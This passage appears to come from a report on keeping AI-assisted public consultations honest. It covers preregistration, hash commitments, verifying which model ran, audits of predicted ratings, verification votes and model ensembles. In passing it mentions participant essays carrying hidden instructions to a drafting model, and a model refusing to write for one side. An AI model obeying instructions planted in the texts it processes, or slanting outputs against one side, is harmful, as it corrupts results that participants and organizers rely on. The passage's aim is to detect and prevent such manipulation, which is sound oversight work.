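An organizer who fixes the whole procedure before any essays arrive can't try different configurations on those essays until one produces a slate the organizer likes. Scientists call this preregistration. They deposit a dated plan with an independent registry so readers can later compare it with what the researchers did. Baumann and colleagues recommend preregistration for studies that use language models, along with reporting every configuration tried, because they consider manipulated analyses almost undetectable afterward.

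When the organizer of a consultation publishes its plan early, participants can read the plan and adapt their essays to it, a problem that most research doesn't have. Outsiders also need a way to check that the organizer ran the model it named.

### What the plan has to fix

Fish and colleagues described their abortion pilot in unusual detail, so it is a good test of how much a plan would have to specify.

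| Decision | What the pilot's description gives | What a plan should add |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o | The dated version |
| Randomness | A temperature of 1 for drafting statements | Random seeds, or a rule for drawing them |
| Prompts | The text, with lightly edited formatting | The exact files |
| Excluded submissions | Six of 110, which the researchers picked out by hand | Criteria, and who applies them |
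| Filter on statements | Its purpose | Its prompt or code |
| Slate size and voting rule | Five places and the greedy rule | A tie-break |
| Failed outputs | The researchers ignored them | The number of retries, and what happens after the last one |

The model's name needs to include a date because a provider can release several versions under one name. Boehmer and colleagues, for example, identify their model as GPT-4o-2024-11-20.

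The way an organizer handles failed outputs can change the slate. In the pilot, GPT-4o occasionally returned a badly formatted draft, so the pool was sometimes slightly smaller than planned. Fish and colleagues argue that retrying could only have improved their results. That is reasonable if failures are random, but a model that refuses to write for one side will fail more often on that side's statements. The handling of missing ratings can also change the slate. Suppose the model fails to return p4's rating of norm C in the original six-person consultation. The slate is A and B if the organizer counts the missing rating as 0, but A and C if the organizer fills in 3, the average of the other five ratings of C.

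The organizer also needs a rule for choosing random seeds. A seed is a number that determines a whole sequence of apparently random choices, such as which 50 points the procedure uses to group participants. An organizer that picks the seed after reading the essays can try thousands of seeds and keep the one whose result it likes. It could instead take the seed from a public event that it can't influence, such as a national lottery draw on the day after submissions close. It would have to fix the list of accepted submissions before the draw, because otherwise it could adjust the list until the seed gave a result it liked.

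Plans may also fail for innocent reasons, such as the provider retiring the model or someone finding a bug. The plan can name a backup model, set a failure rate above which the organizer will use it, and let someone who hasn't seen any slates decide whether to switch. If the organizer departs from the plan, it should publish the results of both the original and revised procedures wherever the original can still run.

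### What preregistration prevents

In the earlier example, an organizer who tried all 20 independent configurations had an 88% chance of finding one that produced the favored norm. The chance falls to 10% if the organizer must register a single configuration and knows nothing about how it will perform.

But before registering a configuration, an organizer can survey a private sample or simulate participants with a model, run all 20 configurations on those answers, and register one that produced the favored norm. If such a configuration produces that norm again on the real essays half the time, the organizer's chance of success is about 45%. This is half of the 88% chance that at least one configuration succeeds in the trial run, plus a little for the cases in which none does. Preregistration therefore protects less when opinions are easier to predict, such as when earlier surveys have already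 shown roughly what people think.

Thomas and colleagues suggest making rehearsal harder by registering the plan before the model that will carry it out is released. Rehearsing on the previous model would have been nearly useless in their food-diary test, though more helpful in their peer-review test. But nobody can check the future model's accuracy when the plan is made, and a developer that runs its own consultation could still rehearse on its next model before anyone else has access.

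Some organizers don't need to search. The slanted model in the six-person example would give B both places just as reliably if the organizer had registered it a year earlier. Preregistration also doesn't prevent loaded questions or a convenient slate size. Publication lets critics object before the consultation starts, and they can recognize a loaded question by reading it. But they can't detect a model's directional errors from its name or prompt, so they would need independent tests of its accuracy.

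An organizer can also abandon a consultation that is going badly and start another, though a public registry at least leaves a record of the first. The plan doesn't bind the developer, who can still change a hosted model even if the organizer follows every step.

### What existing projects have published

Fish and colleagues placed their participants' full responses in a public repository. The appendix to their paper contains the prompts for summarizing answers, scoring participants on the 50 points, predicting ratings and drafting statements, as well as the prompts used for the example statements and the rival slate. With these materials, others could rebuild the pilot approximately but not exactly, because the formatting of a prompt can affect a model's output and the filter's details are missing.

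Other researchers, including Hafid and colleagues and Gudiño and colleagues, have reused data from the Habermas Machine. Even with the code as well, an outsider couldn't reproduce the original predictions, because they came from the developers' specially trained version of Chinchilla. Google DeepMind has never released Chinchilla's weights, the learned numbers that determine what a model does. Anyone who has the predicted rankings can still apply the Schulze method, which is public.

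Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, propose a more general kind of disclosure, the Democratic System Card. An organization or its critics would use it to assess a whole decision process, including whether outsiders can follow what happened, whether the process withstands manipulation, whether the organization has publicly committed to the outcome, and whether anyone can hold it to account. The card is part of the Democracy Levels framework, which ranks processes from 0 to 5 by how much power the organization has given up. At level 1, the organization chooses the question and interprets the answer as it likes. At level 2, the result takes effect unless the organization amends or vetoes it by a procedure fixed in advance, and from level 3 it is binding.

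The levels matter for preregistration because an organizer at level 1 can register every prompt and then ignore the slate. It can also change the norms before they reach a model. Ovadya and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, in which a roughly representative group of Americans proposed and evaluated principles for an AI system. The principles were deduplicated and slightly changed before Anthropic trained a research model on them, and Anthropic later used one clause in training a model it deployed. Those changes may have been harmless, but a complete plan would cover them too. The card can't replace the plan, because an organizer could fill it in honestly for a process that uses a slanted model.

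### What an outsider could rerun

The human ratings from the abortion pilot will stay usable longest. The 100 people in the second survey rated all ten statements on the two slates, so anyone can again match people to statements and search for groups with a complaint under BJR, without needing a language model for either task.

The predictions are more fragile because companies retire their models. OpenAI (2026) removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, though developers could still use it through the API at that point. *Deprecation notice*, a post on the company's developer forum, listed several specialized versions of GPT-4o for shutdown that July, and GPT-4o itself appears to be scheduled for shutdown in January 2027. Some models are retired faster. OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns includes a version of an image model dated December 16, 2025, which will stop working on December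 1, 2026, six months after the company gave notice.

A replacement model may also lack a feature that the method needs. In their first pilot, Fish and colleagues predicted ratings with the base version of GPT-4, partly because OpenAI didn't provide token probabilities at the time for the version trained on human feedback.

Even an available model won't necessarily give the same output for the same input. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites an experiment in which one Qwen3 model, given the same input 1,000 times with random sampling switched off, produced 80 different outputs. Computers round off numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions slightly changes the total, and that order depends on how many other requests the server is handling. These small differences can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and the rest of the text may then differ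 too.

An organizer can avoid much of this trouble by publishing every output along with the prompts. The log would be small, because under the pilot's rules GPT-4o wrote at most 35 candidate statements, which means at most 3,500 predicted ratings for 100 participants. With those ratings and a fixed tie-break, anyone could recompute the slate exactly, even after the model was no longer available. They would still have to trust that the ratings came from the model.

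Publishing the essays is harder, because people may reveal private experiences in them. The pilot's consent form told participants that the researchers would anonymize their answers immediately and might publish them. An organizer that doesn't ask for permission to publish beforehand may be unable to let outsiders repeat the predictions.

### Published prompts and strategic participants

A participant who knows the prompts can word an essay to suit them. For example, the pilot's drafting prompt instructs the model to leave out anything on which the members of a group fundamentally disagree, so a participant who has read it knows that calling an objection fundamental is a good way to keep a proposal out of their group's drafts. Participants can also use the prediction prompt to test versions of an essay on the model. This is especially easy with an open model, because nobody can limit or monitor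 the tests.

Nobody seems to have measured how much participants gain from seeing the prompts. The gain may be modest, since they would still have to guess what everyone else will write. A well-funded campaign can survey people to find out, so it would benefit more from published prompts than an ordinary participant would.

Keeping the prompts secret also has drawbacks. Outsiders can't object to a slanted prompt they haven't seen, and the organizer's staff can leak it to their friends. Secrecy also protects a prompt for only one consultation, because anyone can study it before the next. A sensible compromise is to publish the questions, the rules for taking part, the slate size, the voting rule and the intended use of the results from the start, and to withhold the prompts and the wording of any automatic filter until submissions close. Participants need the information published at the start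 to decide whether to take part, and it reveals little about how the model processes an essay.

### Commit and reveal

If the organizer simply kept the prompts secret until the end, it could rewrite them after reading the essays. Commit-and-reveal prevents this with a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash. A standard function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. Changing a single comma produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same one. The procedure would run as follows:

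1. The organizer puts the prompts, settings and other sealed rules in one file and publishes the file's fingerprint.
2. Participants submit their essays.
3. The organizer closes submissions, then publishes a fingerprint of the accepted essays.
4. It draws the seed from the public event and runs the process.
5. It publishes the original file, and anyone can compute the fingerprint and compare it with the one from step 1.

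The file should also contain a long random string. Otherwise, someone who guessed that the organizer would reuse a published prompt and set the penalty for vagueness to either 1 or 2 could compute the fingerprints of both possible files and see which one matched.

An organizer can still cheat by publishing 360 fingerprints in different places, one for each configuration, and later revealing only the file that gave the slate it liked best. A single registry that accepts one entry per consultation would stop this. The rules should also void the result if the organizer refuses to reveal the file. Otherwise, it could keep an embarrassing prompt hidden forever. Participants can't check the file for slant until it is revealed, although an outsider they trust could read it earlier under a promise of secrecy.

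The method is old and takes little effort, but there seems to be no published case of an organizer using it for a consultation's prompts.

### Checking that the declared model ran

A fingerprint of the plan can't show that the organizer followed it. The wrong model may run even when nobody intends to deceive. Karvonen and colleagues report that some companies hosting the open model Kimi K2 matched a reference copy's use of tools only 61–72% of the time. They also report that a bug at Anthropic degraded its models' answers for weeks before the company noticed.

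The simplest remedy is to use a model with open weights. The organizer publishes a fingerprint of the weights so that an outsider can check that they have downloaded the same file and rerun the process. The developer can't retire or quietly change a copy that others already have. But rounding can make the rerun's output differ from the original, so the outsider needs a way to tell whether a mismatch comes from rounding or from a substituted model.

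DiFR, the method that Karvonen and colleagues developed, does this by sharing the random seed. At each step, a model gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a score ℓ. A common way to sample is to add random noise *g*, multiplied by the temperature *T*, and choose the token with the highest total:

z = ℓ + T · g

The checker runs its own copy of the model on the provider's text with the same seed, so the noise is identical and any difference in the totals must come from the scores. It then measures how far the total for the provider's token falls below the total for the token the checker would have chosen. Suppose the checker's totals are 2.40 for a rating of 5, 2.39 for a rating of 4 and −2.80 for a rating of 0. Rounding could explain the gap of 0.01 if the provider reported 4, but not the gap of 5.20 if it reported 0.

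The checker averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the result with runs known to be honest. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly in honest runs. Within 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly distinguish a full model from a compressed copy that stores its weights less precisely. It also detected a wrong seed, so it could expose an organizer who had tried several seeds and published the most convenient output. Small changes were harder to detect when the two sides used different hardware. With one Qwen3 model, a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 was hard to tell from ordinary variation.

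The provider does no extra work, and the checker can process finished text faster than the provider generated it. For predicted ratings that average over token probabilities, as in the pilots, a checker would presumably compare the probabilities directly and allow for rounding.

Other methods record a fingerprint of the model's internal calculations instead of sharing a seed. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a fingerprint shows only that the model could have processed a text, not that it wrote it. An organizer could write the winning norm by hand, run it through the declared model and obtain a valid record.

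Outsiders have no reference copy of a closed model, but they can sample its answers when the organizer registers the plan and again during the consultation, then test statistically whether both samples came from the same source. The test could reveal that a developer had switched versions, but it wouldn't verify any particular rating.

### Trusted hardware and zero-knowledge proofs

Trusted hardware also works for closed models. A protected area of a chip loads the program and weights, computes their fingerprint and signs a certificate with a key the manufacturer built in. The model runs more or less as usual, so this should cost much less than a mathematical proof, though nobody seems to have estimated the cost for a consultation. Outsiders have to trust the manufacturer and the security of the chip.

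A zero-knowledge proof removes the need for that trust. The provider first publishes a fingerprint of its secret weights, then proves that those weights produced a given output from a given input, without revealing them. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) splits the proof into one part per layer of the model so that several machines can work on it at once. *VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on reward models, which score texts much as an extrapolator rates statements. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) also gives times for two earlier systems, zkGPT and zkLLM. The figures come from different hardware, so they are only a rough guide.

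| System | Model | Time to produce a proof |
|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | About 25 seconds |
| NanoZK | GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters | About 14 minutes, or 2 minutes on 12 processors (projected) |
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | Under 15 minutes |
| VRMaaS | Reward models with 1 to 8 billion parameters | 49.8–206.1 seconds per score |

At the VRMaaS rates, proving all 3,500 possible predictions from the abortion pilot one after another would take between two and eight days. Checking the proofs, at 1.94–5.11 seconds each, would add two to five hours. A consultation that lasts weeks has time for both. Proving that a model drafted the statements would take much longer, because each token needs its own pass through the model. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate of 18 days of proving for 2,000 tokens with zkLLM, after 23 days of preparation.

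The estimate for the predictions is also optimistic. Liao and colleagues' largest model is small by current standards, and they tested inputs of up to 1,024 tokens, while some of the pilot's participants wrote more than 1,300 words. The provable versions of the models also agreed with the originals on only 93.5–99% of pairwise comparisons, and that much disagreement could change the result of a close contest.

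A valid proof can also be attached to the wrong request. When Liao and colleagues tested a generic proof, it remained valid after they swapped details such as which request it belonged to. In a consultation, an organizer might present a genuine proof of a high rating that the model had predicted from someone else's essay. Liao and colleagues' own system ties each proof to one request, one set of weights and one configuration. But the proof doesn't cover the step that turns the text into numbers, so a checker would have to verify separately that the model received the right essay.

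If the weights are secret, the proof shows only that the output came from the weights behind the published fingerprint. Gong and colleagues stress that it doesn't show that those weights are the model the provider advertised. Anyone can check an open model by comparing the fingerprint with that of the public file. For a closed model, an independent tester would have to examine the model behind the fingerprint before the consultation. Later proofs could then show that the organizer used the model the tester examined, but not that it predicts people's views fairly. Liao and colleagues explicitly don't claim that a model with valid proofs is unbiased.

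## Outside audits of the model's predictions

An outside auditor can test whether the predictions are accurate, usually without access to the model's weights.

| Test | Access the auditor needs | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun a random sample of logged calls | The log, exact prompts and settings, and the same model version | Altered or invented predictions |
| Compare predictions with ratings the organizer hasn't seen | The predictions, and participants willing to rate statements | Inaccurate predictions |
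| Compare errors across viewpoints | The same ratings, and information about participants' views | Directional error |
| Change a participant's stated politics or writing style but not the opinion | Essays, prompts and the model | Predictions that depend on who seems to be writing |

The organizer already holds most of this material. The main obstacle to sharing it with auditors is privacy, because essays can identify the people who wrote them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI companies show sensitive material to part of an auditing team, on site and under a nondisclosure agreement. The organizer could do the same with essays.

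### Rerunning logged calls

Suppose the organizer altered 5% of the predictions in its log. A randomly chosen prediction is then genuine with a probability of 0.95, and the chance that 59 random predictions are all genuine is

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048.

If 5% of the logged predictions were altered, an auditor who reruns 59 randomly chosen calls has a 95% chance of finding at least one alteration, provided the calls can be reproduced. That chance is almost the same for a log of 3,500 predictions as for a log of a million. The organizer must hand over the complete log before the auditor draws the sample. Otherwise, the organizer could restore the original values of the predictions the auditor is going to check.

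Fewer alterations are harder to find. If the organizer altered only 1% of the predictions, the auditor would need 299 calls for the same chance of success. Even one altered prediction may change a slate. In the original six-person example, lowering p4's predicted rating of C to 0 replaces C with B. If an organizer altered one prediction out of 3,500, a random sample of 59 would include it less than 2% of the time, so the auditor should also rerun every prediction that decided a close contest. In a consultation the size of the abortion pilot, it would be simpler to rerun all the predictions.

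Reproducing the calls is the harder part. Besides rounding differences, Brundage and colleagues report that providers have updated models during outside evaluations, limited how many requests evaluators could send, or switched to a weaker or compressed version without notice when their servers were busy. If 2% of honest predictions fail to match when rerun, a sample of 59 has a 70% chance of containing at least one mismatch. The auditor needs to know this background rate of mismatches before accusing anyone, and should consider how large each mismatch is.

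A log can also be perfectly genuine and still contain slanted predictions. The model that overrates B and underrates A would pass every rerun.

### Comparing predictions with people's ratings

To detect a slant, the auditor needs ratings from people. In the abortion pilot, the researchers tested accuracy against ratings of example statements, which they already had. An organizer who already has the ratings could adjust its prompt until the predictions matched them. An auditor would instead collect new ratings of the statements competing for the slate, after the organizer had submitted its predictions. Fish and colleagues acknowledge that the 100 original participants never saw the statements written from their answers, so nobody knows how those people would have rated them. An organizer who wants this test has to ask participants at the start for permission to contact them again.

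Asking a second language model to judge the predictions would be cheaper than using human raters but much less informative, since the general-purpose models that Zhu and colleagues tested agreed only weakly with human judges. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026), an untested proposal, also recommends human raters for judging whether a text represents people fairly. It cites a study of mental health advice in which model judges consistently overrated other models' answers.

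Averaging the model's errors across all norms can hide a slant. In the six-person example, the slanted model's overestimates of B cancel its underestimates of A, so its errors average zero. The auditor has to average the signed errors separately for each norm, and then for each group of participants.

Comparing a model's errors for people who liked a norm with its errors for people who disliked it makes every imperfect model look biased. Predictions can't fall outside the 0 to 6 scale, so any error must be an underestimate for someone who rated the norm at 6 and an overestimate for someone who rated it at 0. Auditors can avoid this by grouping participants by their earlier answers or their ratings of other statements.

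Minorities are particularly hard to define. Zhu and colleagues identified them in two ways, by asking people whether they were in a minority and by using software. Fewer than 10% of the people identified by either method were identified by both. People who placed themselves in a minority often expressed uncertainty, such as wanting more data on tariffs. The software picked out people with rare arguments or uses of AI, including one who consulted it about fermenting kombucha. An audit that used only one definition could therefore miss errors affecting the other group.

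Small groups also need a larger share of the sample than they have of the population. If the errors have a standard deviation of one rating level, 400 randomly chosen participants are enough to estimate the average error to within about 0.1 level. A group that makes up a tenth of them contributes 40 people, so its average error can be estimated only to within about 0.3. An auditor who suspects that the predictions are worse for a particular minority should invite more of its members, then weight the results to correct for this when estimating the overall average.

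### Swapping politics and style

The auditor can also test the model on pairs of essays that express the same opinion, with the writer mentioning being a conservative in one and a liberal in the other. Suppose that across 100 pairs, the predicted rating of a privacy norm is on average 0.3 levels lower for the conservative version, and the differences have a standard deviation of 1. The margin of error is 1.96 × 1/√100, or about 0.2, so the label almost certainly affects the predictions.

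A gap between the model's predictions for conservatives and liberals isn't by itself evidence of a mistake, because a political label carries some information. The auditor would have to compare it with the gap between real conservatives and liberals who expressed similar opinions. If the predictions differed by 0.3 and the human ratings didn't differ, that would show that the model relies too heavily on the label.

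Some changes in style are easier to interpret than others. Spelling mistakes and nonstandard grammar reveal little about whether someone wants chatbots to delete old conversations, so correcting them shouldn't change the prediction much. Rewriting an angry essay in a calm tone may reasonably change it, because anger is a sign of strong opposition. Assistants that polish text can also alter the opinion it expresses, so people who don't know the purpose of the test should check that both versions make the same point.

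Zaghouani suggests testing the drafting step with a related method he calls knockout regeneration. The auditor removes one participant's essay, has the model write the statement again and sees what changes. An essay with far more influence than the others might contain a hidden instruction. The auditor would need several runs with and without each essay, because the wording also varies by chance. Zaghouani estimates that these tests would add 50–60% to the cost of tracing statements back to their sources.

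### Correcting a predicted majority

An audit can improve an estimate as well as reveal its errors. Suppose 10,000 people take part in a consultation, and the model predicts that 62% of them approve of a norm. The auditor asks a random sample of 400 of them whether they approve, and finds that approval is 9 percentage points lower than the model predicted for those people. The obvious correction is to subtract 9 points from the model's 62%, which gives 53%.

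Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, provide the general method and its margin of error. Let *f* be the model's prediction for a person and *Y* the person's real answer, with 1 for approval and 0 for disapproval. If there are *N* people with predictions and *n* people whom the auditor has checked, the estimate is

average of f over all N + average of (Y − f) over the n checked people.

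The margin of error at 95% confidence is

1.96 × √(s²/n + v²/N),

where *s* is the standard deviation of the human-minus-model gap, Y − f, and *v* is the standard deviation of the predictions. With *s* = 0.5, the first term under the root is 0.25/400 = 0.000625. The second is only about 0.000024, because *N* is so large. The margin is therefore 5 points, and the estimate is 53%, give or take 5. Approval could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 58%, so the organizer can't claim that a majority approves. If the estimate stayed at 53%, the auditor would need to check about 1,200 people to rule out a figure below 50%.

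The correction works even if the model is badly biased, because the sample measures the bias. Mozer (2026) argues in *PPI is the Difference Estimator* that the correction is algebraically the same as a method survey statisticians developed in the 1970s, so auditors can draw on decades of work on how to choose and divide a sample.

The model contributes surprisingly little in this example. Wei and Zhu (2026) explain in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* that predictions make an estimate more precise only if the gap varies less from person to person than the human answers do. When 53% of people approve, yes-or-no answers have a standard deviation of 0.5, the same as the gap's. The 400 ratings alone would therefore have given a margin of 4.9 points, slightly better than the 5.0 points with the predictions. The model isn't especially bad. If its predictions are all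 yes or no, a gap with this average and spread means that it is right about 74% of people, wrongly predicts approval for about 17%, and wrongly predicts disapproval for about 8%.

As a remedy, *PPI++* (2023) proposes multiplying the predictions by a weight. A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the model. Here, a weight of about one half would reduce the margin to 4.3 points, as if the auditor had asked 516 people instead of 400. The gain is useful, but approval could still be below 50%.

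Tests on real surveys have found gains of a similar or smaller size. Wei and Zhu applied the method to 83 opinion and health questions from two US surveys. Conventional statistical models increased the effective sample size by about 7–12%, and language models helped less. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) reports that simulated answers alone had biases of 24–86%, which fell below 5% after correction with human answers. When the number of human answers was fixed, using most of them for correction worked better than using most of them to train the model. Both studies concern survey simulation, and an extrapolator that has people's essays may predict better.

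The method assumes that the people checked are a random sample and that nobody has used their answers to adjust the model or prompt. Nonresponse can break the first assumption. Suppose only half of the people the auditor invites reply, the gap among them is −9 points, and there is no gap among the others. The true average gap is then −4.5 points and true approval is 57.5%, but the auditor will report 53%.

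An overall approval rate also doesn't determine a slate under the greedy rule. For the first of five places, the auditor can estimate whether at least 20% of participants would rate a norm at 5 or more. But later places depend on which participants have already left, and the auditor can't identify them from an average correction.

### The verification vote

Fish and colleagues suggest testing the slate with a vote when the stakes are high. Participants rate the slate and one another's statements, and the organizer adopts the slate only if none of those statements reveals a BJR violation.

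Once each participant has an assigned statement on the slate, the auditor counts, for every rival statement and every rating level, the people who rate the rival at that level or higher and their assigned statement below that level. A count of *n*/*k* or more is a violation. The organizer should fix the assignment rule beforehand, because a violation under one assignment might disappear under another, and a slate satisfies BJR if at least one balanced assignment leaves no group with a complaint.

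In the six-person example, the slanted model returned B and B, so everybody's assigned statement is B. Suppose one participant has proposed A. The vote then produces these ratings:

| Participant | A | B | Rates A at 5 or more and B below 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | 6 | 4 | Yes |
| p2 | 6 | 4 | Yes |
| p3 | 5 | 4 | Yes |
| p4 | 2 | 5 | No |
| p5 | 1 | 4 | No |
| p6 | 1 | 2 | No |

Three people share a complaint, which is just enough to deserve a statement, so the organizer must reject the slate even though the model looked accurate on average. Fish and colleagues suggest either repeating the process or choosing a slate that satisfies BJR from the statements people have voted on. They argue that the second option does no worse than a process without a language model, however corrupt the model's output is. If A, B and C were all on the ballot, the greedy rule applied to the real ratings would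 return A and C.

The guarantee holds only if someone has proposed A. If the only rival on the ballot were C, p5 and p6 would prefer it to B but p4 wouldn't, and the slate of B and B would stand. An auditor could reduce this risk by adding statements that the organizer's filter removed, or statements written by another developer's model. The vote also can't detect manipulation when the resulting slate still satisfies BJR. The slate of D and B from the earlier example, in which the organizer wrote D to help B get selected, would have passed.

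Turnout can also decide the result, because abstentions favor the slate. If p3 doesn't vote, only two people object, which is too few to block the slate whether the organizer counts the five voters or all six participants. Zaghouani recommends a minimum turnout for the final vote, but five voters out of six would meet almost any minimum.

People can also vote strategically. In a consultation with 100 participants and five places, any 20 people can block a slate by rating one rival statement a 6 and their assigned statements lower. Whether this helps them depends on what happens after the slate is blocked. If the process is repeated, everyone gets another chance, including an organizer whose allies blocked a slate it disliked. The organizer has less freedom if the new slate is chosen from statements already on the ballot, under a rule it announced in advance.

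Having participants rate every statement also takes a lot of time. If 100 participants each propose one statement, everyone has to rate 105 statements, including the five on the slate. At 20 seconds each, this takes 35 minutes, longer than the 26 minutes that the median participant spent on the abortion pilot's first survey. With 10,000 participants, the full ballot would require about 100 million ratings. Participants could each rate a few statements, but filling in the missing ratings with predictions would mean relying on the model that the vote is supposed to check. A random panel that rates a shorter list seems more practical, although someone would have to choose the list.

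The calculation is manageable. *Question the Questions* (2025) presents fast algorithms for checking justified representation, the older condition, when people give ratings instead of approvals. The study applied them to past deliberations to compare questions chosen by a moderator, selected from participants' proposals or written by language models. Fish and colleagues didn't hold a verification vote in their pilot. GPT-4o wrote both slates they compared, so a position it tends to overlook could have been missing from both.

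### Who appoints and pays the auditor

An organizer that hires its own auditor can choose one who is likely to be lenient, or commission several audits and publish only the most favorable. Brundage and colleagues warn that when auditors compete for contracts from the companies they examine, audits can become formalities, as they say happened in finance before the 2008 crisis. AI evaluators also depend on developers for access to future models, which gives them a reason to soften criticism.

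Brundage and colleagues propose safeguards that include disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that prevent companies from shopping for a favorable auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and the industry. Insurers, regulators or an industry-wide levy, rather than the audited company, could pay for the audit. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular arrangement, because there is little evidence about which works best.

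Participants in a consultation have an interest in an honest result, so a panel of them, drawn by lot, could appoint the auditor and receive the full report. An AI company doesn't already have such a group. The organizer would set aside money for the audit before collecting any essays, so that it couldn't withdraw funding after seeing an unwelcome slate.

An outside audit needn't be expensive. Zaghouani puts the pay of online survey participants at $12–$15 an hour. At that rate, 400 people who each spend ten minutes rating the leading norms would cost $800–$1,000, plus fees and the auditor's own time. A campaign group or newspaper could afford this, but it would still need the organizer's permission to see the predictions and contact participants, so control over access probably matters more than money.

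### Whether audit rules cover consultations

Most work on auditing AI concerns safety and security. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover deliberate misuse, unintended behavior, information security and social harms such as addiction to AI. Misjudging participants might count as unintended behavior, since that category includes harm to third parties from unreliable performance. But these audits would examine the model's developer, so they would miss an organizer that wrote a slanted prompt or filtered out a popular norm. In practice, when companies give outside evaluators non-public information, the evaluators mostly study deceptive behavior and biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks.

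The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to undergo independent external evaluations, if they can find qualified evaluators. Signing is voluntary but helps a company show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed by January 2026. The code applies to developers, so it places no duty on a charity or city council that runs a consultation with somebody else's model.

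It isn't clear that any law or company commitment made in 2026 goes further. A rule that covered consultations would have to give auditors the organizer's prompts, logs and selection procedure, and a way to reach participants, none of which comes with permission to test a model for dangerous capabilities.

An organizer can still accept such an audit by contract. Zaghouani recommends independent auditors with access to the logs, and binding terms on how anyone may use the results. Auditors should also check more than the predictions. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, evaluates public deliberations with a questionnaire that covers how the organizers set the question and who had the final say on the design. An accurate model can't correct for a loaded question, and an auditor who only compares predicted ratings with human ones wouldn't notice it.

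## Using several models to check one another

An audit needs people to rate statements, which takes time and money. An organizer can also compare the extrapolator's predictions with those of other models, hoping that a slanted model will stand out. Organizers can use several models in four main ways.

| Design | Procedure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Several models predict each rating, and the organizer uses the mean | One extreme model can move the result |
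| Median | As above, but the organizer uses the middle prediction | It fails if most of the models share a lean |
| Nomination | Parties with opposing interests each choose a model | Each party gains from a model that exaggerates |
| Competition | Several models write statements, and people rate them | People can rate only so many statements |

Fish and colleagues call part of their method an ensemble, but they used a single model, GPT-4o, to write and score all the candidate statements. They tested the drafting prompt on 1,000 random groups of four people, comparing statements by their lowest predicted rating within the group. One attempt by GPT-4o beat all four members' own statements 61.1% of the time, and the best of four attempts did so 79.0% of the time. Repeated attempts therefore helped with unreliable drafting, but they couldn't correct GPT-4o's leanings.

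### What an average removes

Suppose *m* models predict the same rating. Their errors each have variance *s*², and the errors of any two models have correlation *r*. The variance of the average is the sum of the *m* variances and the *m*(*m* − 1) covariances, divided by *m*²:

[m·s² + m(m − 1)·r·s²] / m² = s²[r + (1 − r)/m].

With *s* = 1, *r* = 0.6 and *m* = 5, this is 0.6 + 0.4/5 = 0.68. The typical error falls from 1 rating level to √0.68, or about 0.82. Five models with independent errors would reduce it to about 0.45, but with a correlation of 0.6, even a thousand models would only reduce it to about 0.77.

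The formula covers only errors that scatter around zero. If every model also overrates norm B by one point, the average does too, however many models the organizer adds. In the six-person example, averaging two accurate models with the slanted one gives the correct slate of A and C, but averaging one accurate model with two slanted ones gives B and B.

### The effect of one captured model

Suppose four honest models predict that a participant would rate a norm at 4, 4, 5 and 5, and a captured fifth model predicts 0. The average and median of the four honest predictions are both 4.5. Adding the captured model lowers the average to 3.6 but the median only to 4.

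Averaging the predictions of five models can let one of them decide the slate. In the six-person example, suppose four models predict every rating correctly, while a captured model predicts that everybody would rate A at 0 and B at 6. Averaging lowers A's third-best rating from 5 to 4 and raises B's from 4 to 4.4. B wins the first place and then the second. Taking the median instead gives A and C, because the four accurate models determine the median of every prediction.

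As long as fewer than half the models are captured, the median can't fall outside the range of the uncaptured models' predictions, but it can still move within that range. If all five models predict that the first participant would rate a rival norm at 4.2, the drop from 4.5 to 4 reverses that person's predicted preference. The median is least useful when competing norms have similar ratings and the uncaptured models already disagree about them. It also fails if someone influences several models at once, as a government might by setting neutrality rules for all its contractors.

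### How often different models make the same mistake

Evidence from related tasks suggests that *r* is high. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined answers to multiple-choice exam questions on two public leaderboards. Among the 71 models on Helm, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses among the wrong options. Among the 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for guessing.

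Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. One Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the two had no publicly stated connection. An organizer can therefore hire two companies and get two nearly identical models. Choosing the most accurate models also tends to increase the overlap.

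In a task closer to predicting approval, Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and compared the models' ratings with their own. Their regression gives a correlation of about 0.65 between the errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies. This is close to the 0.6 in the example above, though the correct ratings came from the researchers, not from job applicants or employers.

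More recently, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models answering a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The comparison is slightly unfair to the vote, since an organizer wouldn't know beforehand which model was best. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, so on about 14% of questions the vote missed a correct answer that some model had given.

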